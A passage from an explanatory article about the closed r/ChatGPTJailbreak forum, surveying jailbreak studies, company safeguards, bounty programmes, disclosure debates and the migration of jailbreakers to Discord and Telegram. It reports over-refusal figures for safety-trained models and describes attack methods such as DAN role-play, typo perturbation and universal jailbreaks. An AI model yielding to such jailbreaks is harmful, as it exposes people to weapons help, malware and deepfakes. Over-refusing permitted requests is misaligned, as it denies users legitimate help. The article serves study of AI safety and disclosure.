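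Experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, while some novices failed every time. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 experts began by asking directly for the story, and ChatGPT refused them all. Most experts imitated known jailbreaks, sometimes even using the name DAN. Novices who made more progress wrote a wider variety of prompts, possibly because they knew fewer examples.

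If that explanation is right, a forum full of working prompts may make its readers more successful and less inventive. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't assign participants to read a forum, and they rated their own expertise. Few rated themselves 8 or above, the level one would expect of the forum's regular writers.

Jailbreaking, in the loose sense of trying to get an answer that a chatbot has refused to give, is common among people with no known connection to a forum. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter of the 906 had tried this, including about two thirds of those who remembered a refusal.

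They gave three reasons about equally often: to explore the chatbot's limits (129 people), for entertainment (121) and to get specific information (120). Some gave more than one. Women made up 42 per cent of the weekly users but only 26 per cent of those who had tried.

Since 36 per cent of the adults screened were weekly users, about 9 per cent of UK adults, or several million people, had done this at least once. That is many times the subreddit's peak membership. But the survey's definition covers anyone who pushed back against a refusal. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" often describes the behaviour better than "jailbreaking". The answers are also self-reported, and people may forget attempts or prefer not to mention them.

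Studies of larger Reddit forums also found much playful use. Heuser and Vulpius (2026), in *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, observed r/chatgpt and r/midjourney, a forum for an image generator, but not r/ChatGPTJailbreak. They treat jailbreaking as one of three ways in which early users got used to generative AI together, along with role-play and "what if" games. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025), in *Interrogating AI*, classified 372 randomly selected posts made on r/ChatGPT by 9 January 2023 and found that 54 per cent were about playful uses. They had first sampled the 200 most-commented posts, but dropped that sample because it leaned towards controversy. Press accounts of jailbreaking, which tend to start from viral posts, may have the same bias.

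*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* reports that the subreddit's median user posted once and that only 32 of more than 89,000 users posted over 50 times. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern among jailbreak authors, most of whom shared a single prompt, so a few prolific writers are unlikely to represent the rest.

### Repeating the work without the forum

Since the ban, nobody can repeat Shen and colleagues' data collection on the live forum or check how many prompts it missed. Researchers can still study the text of early prompts because both Shen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues released their datasets. *Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, for example, interprets saved prompts, some from Shen and colleagues' dataset, as a form of resistance to the companies' rules.

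The forum's last two years are the bigger loss, because Shen and colleagues' data from it stops in November 2023. General archives of Reddit may hold later posts, but no published study appears to have used them for this forum. Saved web pages could fill some gaps. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* took its subscriber counts from archived copies of r/ChatGPT's front page, and the same method might show how r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew, if anyone saved its front page often enough.

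Reddit also limits how researchers can collect posts from forums that are still open. A large collection made without permission could count as unauthorised scraping and break Rule 8, the rule Reddit cited when it closed the subreddit. Large studies still appear, such as *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 122,000 conversations from 80 subreddits for creative work. A new study of jailbreakers would be harder because some of them have moved to invitation-only Discord servers.

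### Using posts without asking their authors

The usual argument for using forum posts without consent is that they are public, and jailbreak authors generally wanted others to copy their prompts. Asking everyone for consent would also be impractical because many accounts posted once and may be long abandoned. Shen and colleagues' ethics board accepted a version of this argument.

The same researchers can treat the participants they recruit very differently from the people whose prompts they collect online. Yu and colleagues got permission from their 92 participants to record their sessions and gave each a $15 gift card. They collected the forum prompts with a web crawler and Reddit's data interface. The ethics statement in *JailbreaksOverTime* covers offended readers and the danger of spreading jailbreaks, but not the people who wrote them.

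Leaving out usernames does not fully protect an author, since anyone can search for the exact wording of a post. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng also print post identifiers and the web address pattern needed to open each post, though they replaced sampled posts that had disappeared by the time of their analysis. Deleting a post does not remove copies of its prompt from public datasets. Someone identified as having broken a chatbot company's terms of use could lose their account.

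A dataset without names protects the people who wrote the prompts but also denies them credit. Inie and colleagues' interviewees cared about credit, as did at least one maker of DAN prompts. Asking prompt writers whether they want to be named would be better than applying a general rule.

Discord is a harder case because users asked each other to keep one cluster of prompts off public sites. They wanted to avoid detection, which is a weaker reason for confidentiality than personal privacy, but they had not agreed to publication. Posts from the subreddit's final year could be even more sensitive because, given the reports of bikini deepfakes, an archive might contain pictures of people who had never used the forum.

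Researchers can ask a community's permission before studying it. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that talk to people who post abusive comments, had the agreement of moderators on seven subreddits and recruited 893 participants. The same approach might have worked on r/ChatGPTJailbreak while it was open, but a researcher would now first have to find its former moderators and members.

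## How AI companies responded, and the dispute over whether the forum helped safety

No AI company appears to have named r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a source for its safety work. OpenAI says it has tested its models on publicly known jailbreaks and on others found in ChatGPT traffic. Either group could include prompts from the forum, but OpenAI has not listed them. The clearest commercial use of the forum's text is by NVIDIA, whose auditing service appears to use it indirectly, through Shen and colleagues' dataset.

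Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI (the maker of ChatGLM), Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had acknowledged the report. They write that FlowGPT's security team was investigating, so that site had presumably replied too. They do not mention telling Google, whose PaLM 2 they had tested, or Reddit and Discord, where most of the early prompts appeared.

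Typical jailbreaks had lost most of their effect on GPT-3.5 by November 2023, so OpenAI was probably trying to block them. The study and the forum may not have prompted the change, because OpenAI could see the same prompts in ChatGPT.

### Retraining, filters and tests

The most direct response to a jailbreak is to train the model to refuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes how the company did this with attacker models, which are AI systems that write jailbreaks. OpenAI then measured how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused a fixed set of machine-written jailbreaks.

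| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because the attacker models wrote these prompts to beat earlier GPT models. However, OpenAI took half of them from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

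One weakness of the 2023 safeguard was that it relied on recognising the style or wording of known attacks. When Shen and colleagues put random typos into 10 per cent of the words in their jailbreaks, the best success rate on the November version of GPT-3.5 rose from 0.477 to 0.857. Training against a large and varied supply of attacks is a sensible way to address this.

Filters have changed too. In Shen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's public filter did little against the average jailbreak but cut the success rate of the most effective prompts from 0.994 to 0.563. Astra's filters are more elaborate. For some high-risk uses, one classifier monitors activations, the numbers inside the model as it composes an answer, and pauses the output if it detects signs of harmful content. A separate check then decides whether to block the output. Other classifiers pass conversations about biology, chemistry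 or cyberattacks to a slower model that judges the content.

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, trains its "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the classifiers check an answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic tested the system by having participants try to break it over two months.

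These safeguards also block some legitimate requests. SecureBio, an organisation that tests biological safeguards, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. The makers of DAN complained about excessive refusals in 2023, and a stricter model gives more people the same reason to look for a jailbreak.

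OpenAI's choice of test prompts has changed as well. For its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) used four sets of jailbreaks:

- jailbreaks found in real ChatGPT traffic
- publicly known jailbreaks, attached to OpenAI's standard harmful requests
- jailbreaks written by human red-teamers
- StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common attacks

OpenAI reported results for the later o3 model only on the human red-teamers' prompts and StrongReject. The main published scores for Astra are on machine-written attacks, although OpenAI also checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing had not started working again.

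A public forum is probably less useful to OpenAI as a source of test prompts than it was in 2023. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, and the attackers could read the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. That search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI says it has acted on them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

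### Account bans and X's new terms

In April 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company wanted people to push the limits of its models and that it learned from the results. The spokesperson added that OpenAI would warn or suspend users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies, and might ban them.

In April 2025, OpenAI banned one of the best-known jailbreakers, who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, and restored access the same month. Because OpenAI reversed the ban so quickly, it is poor evidence of a campaign against jailbreakers.

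By 2026 OpenAI could impose milder penalties as well as suspending or banning accounts. It could monitor a suspicious account more closely, make the model refuse more of that user's requests, or restrict access to the model's biology and cyberattack abilities. The bans it publicises are mostly for what people did with ChatGPT. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI banned a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to write and translate social media content.

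X went further, with terms of service that from 15 January 2026 forbid jailbreaking, as well as "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. PiunikaWeb reported that users who break the rule could lose their accounts. The rule clearly covers jailbreaking Grok, the chatbot built into X, but it is less clear whether it also covers posting a ChatGPT jailbreak on X.

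Seven months after the rule took effect, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that many jailbreakers still chose to publish their findings on X. Both writers test AI safeguards, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that does such testing for OpenAI and others.

### What companies pay for

Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. In spring 2023 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Alex Albert's jailbreak posts and said the company was considering a bounty or a network of red-teamers. OpenAI launched a bounty program that April, but it offered nothing for jailbreaks. According to a mirrored news report, the program paid between $200 and $20,000 for security bugs, and OpenAI argued that problems with what a model says did not fit a bug bounty.

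OpenAI has since started paying for a narrow class of jailbreaks. In September 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (a single prompt that works on many different requests) to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Applicants had to pass vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026 OpenAI turned a later version of the scheme into a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

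DAN was an early attempt at a universal jailbreak, so forum members were working on the same kind of problem, but their usual results would still not earn a bounty. OpenAI also opened a public safety bounty in 2026. Its rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, exclude jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or return information easily found with a search engine.

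Anthropic runs a similar private bounty for jailbreaks involving dangerous biology and chemistry, with its own NDA. It also has an unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report to that channel without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open channel to outside pressure. In June 2026, days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to it because of an alleged jailbreak. To comply, Anthropic had to switch the model off for every customer. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, saw the government's report and said that Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems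 but agreed to repair it. She thought the model was working as intended.

The episode shows that the stakes have risen considerably since 2023, when someone who wrote a jailbreak might lose their account, and that experts can disagree about whether something is a jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. Google says this is because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

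In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. This is one person's experience with one company, but xAI's response is hard to defend.

### Informal red teaming and its critics

Most people who have defended public jailbreaking were not talking about r/ChatGPTJailbreak in particular. Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat, made the fullest case for it. According to Freethink's *How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch*, he argued that a thousand enthusiasts will find more weaknesses than ten experts in a laboratory, and that finding them early should make later models safer. He also wanted to expose the values that companies privately build into their models, and to get more people talking about AI.

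Brockman of OpenAI made a similar point, writing that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". Nazneen Rajani, who then led robustness research at the AI company Hugging Face, said that testing such large models takes many creative people.

Few of the subreddit's members posted prompts, so it offered fewer testers than its size suggests. Still, the people behind the 183 accounts in Shen and colleagues' data were a larger group than most professional red teams, and they were unpaid.

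Most of their motives were probably harmless, if they resembled those of jailbreakers whom researchers have interviewed elsewhere. But an author's motives are weak evidence of what readers will do with a prompt.

Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, agreed that jailbreaks help only if people share them. But she argued that the safest course is to tell the company first and publish only if it does nothing, because immediate publication lets criminals use the jailbreak before there is a fix. Albert replied that he and Vaibhav Kumar, a fellow student, had sent their jailbreaks to OpenAI and posted them only after weeks without an answer.

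Albert's reply is a good defence of what the two of them did, but it defends r/ChatGPTJailbreak less well because the forum had no known waiting period before new prompts were made public. A member who posted one there disclosed it to OpenAI and everyone else at the same time.

Public posting might still be justified if it led to quick repairs. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that jailbreaks give an early indication of how people will use AI in unintended ways. Jailbreaks do seem to have given early warning of kinds of misuse, since role-play attacks were public knowledge within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

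The forums were a poor way to get particular prompts fixed, since typical jailbreaks worked almost as well on GPT-3.5 in June 2023 as in March. Computer security researchers traditionally gave a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. Private reports with a similar deadline could hardly have led to slower fixes, and they would have given other people less time to copy the prompts.

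The slow repairs matter because people need no skill to use a shared jailbreak. Shen and colleagues argue that public prompts may do more harm than those generated in laboratories, since they reach more people and work without further effort.

In 2023, it was reasonable to answer that the chatbots could not do much damage. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations tested an early GPT-4 without its safeguards and found it unlikely to be an effective weapon. Frase got answers that might help a money launderer, but thought asking a knowledgeable person would work better.

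That answer has become less convincing. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Neither example has a known link to the subreddit.

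Better safeguards also make each successful jailbreak more valuable. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute could still break every leading model, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Few casual users would spend seven hours on an attack, and many probably lack the skill, but they can skip that work if an expert posts the result. The case for posting jailbreaks openly was therefore much stronger when almost anyone could write one in an afternoon.

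Some jailbreakers have changed their habits. In July 2026 Pliny held back a new method pending disclosure instead of posting it at once.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think that powerful jailbreaks are unsafe to post openly, but they criticise companies for keeping them secret permanently. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5 put every prompt and finding under an NDA, and Anthropic's private programme forbids participants to discuss even repaired flaws without its consent. These terms may prevent a tester from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a short embargo and an independent body that would receive reports, grade them and tell every affected company. University researchers released an early tool for this, FLARE-AI, in July 2026.

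As their complaint suggests, the best argument that the forum helped safety is that its posts left a public record, which Shen and colleagues could collect and test without any company's permission. A jailbreak reported under an NDA may get fixed sooner, but outsiders can't tell whether it was fixed or how long the fix took.

None of these arguments addresses harm to third parties, the most serious charge against the forum in its last year. The bikini deepfakes that WIRED reported did not reveal a model's hidden values, and a later fix does not help a woman whose altered photograph is already online. A defender could fairly say that this called for removing the threads and the people responsible, not for closing the whole forum. Whether that would have been enough depends on how common such posts were and what the moderators did about them, neither of which is known.

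### Where the activity goes when a forum closes

Closing a forum does little for safety if its members continue jailbreaking elsewhere. Some of the subreddit's members did move to Discord, but a third of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' dataset had already come from Discord, so jailbreaking there is not necessarily a result of the ban.

A report by Open Measures, a company that tracks social media activity, found jailbreakers mainly on the anonymous forum 4chan, Discord and the messaging service Telegram. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the report, said in an interview for IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He said they also advertise on X, which often links to the other platforms, though he called this part a subjective interpretation.

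A *Flash Report* from the security company ZeroFox supports parts of that account. ZeroFox reported that people on Telegram were offering jailbreaks for Claude models in June 2026, and that discussion of Fable 5 had reached a dark-web forum within a day of its release. The company calls these jailbreaks "alleged", and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

Sexual deepfakes also have outlets beyond Reddit. ISD, a research institute that studies online harms, analysed 7,616 4chan posts from December 2025 to early March 2026 to see how users discussed making such images without consent. It chose the posts by keyword and did not track users from other sites, so the study can't show whether any of them came from Reddit.

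Serious criminals may not need jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service called Luciferus that appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026. Prices started at $35 a month in the advertisement and $22 on the service's website. The security company Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer and received source code, but did not run it. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download.

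A service like this is more dependable for a criminal than a jailbreak, which may stop working when OpenAI or Anthropic updates its safeguards. Neither closing a subreddit nor fixing a flaw revealed there does anything to stop the service.

The ban probably had more effect on casual users. Some people who would have copied a prompt from a public page won't look for an invitation to a Discord server. This is a real benefit when the prompt produces deepfakes or malware, but a small one when it produces rude jokes. Needing an invitation also keeps out researchers and journalists, including any who might have noticed another thread like the bikini one.
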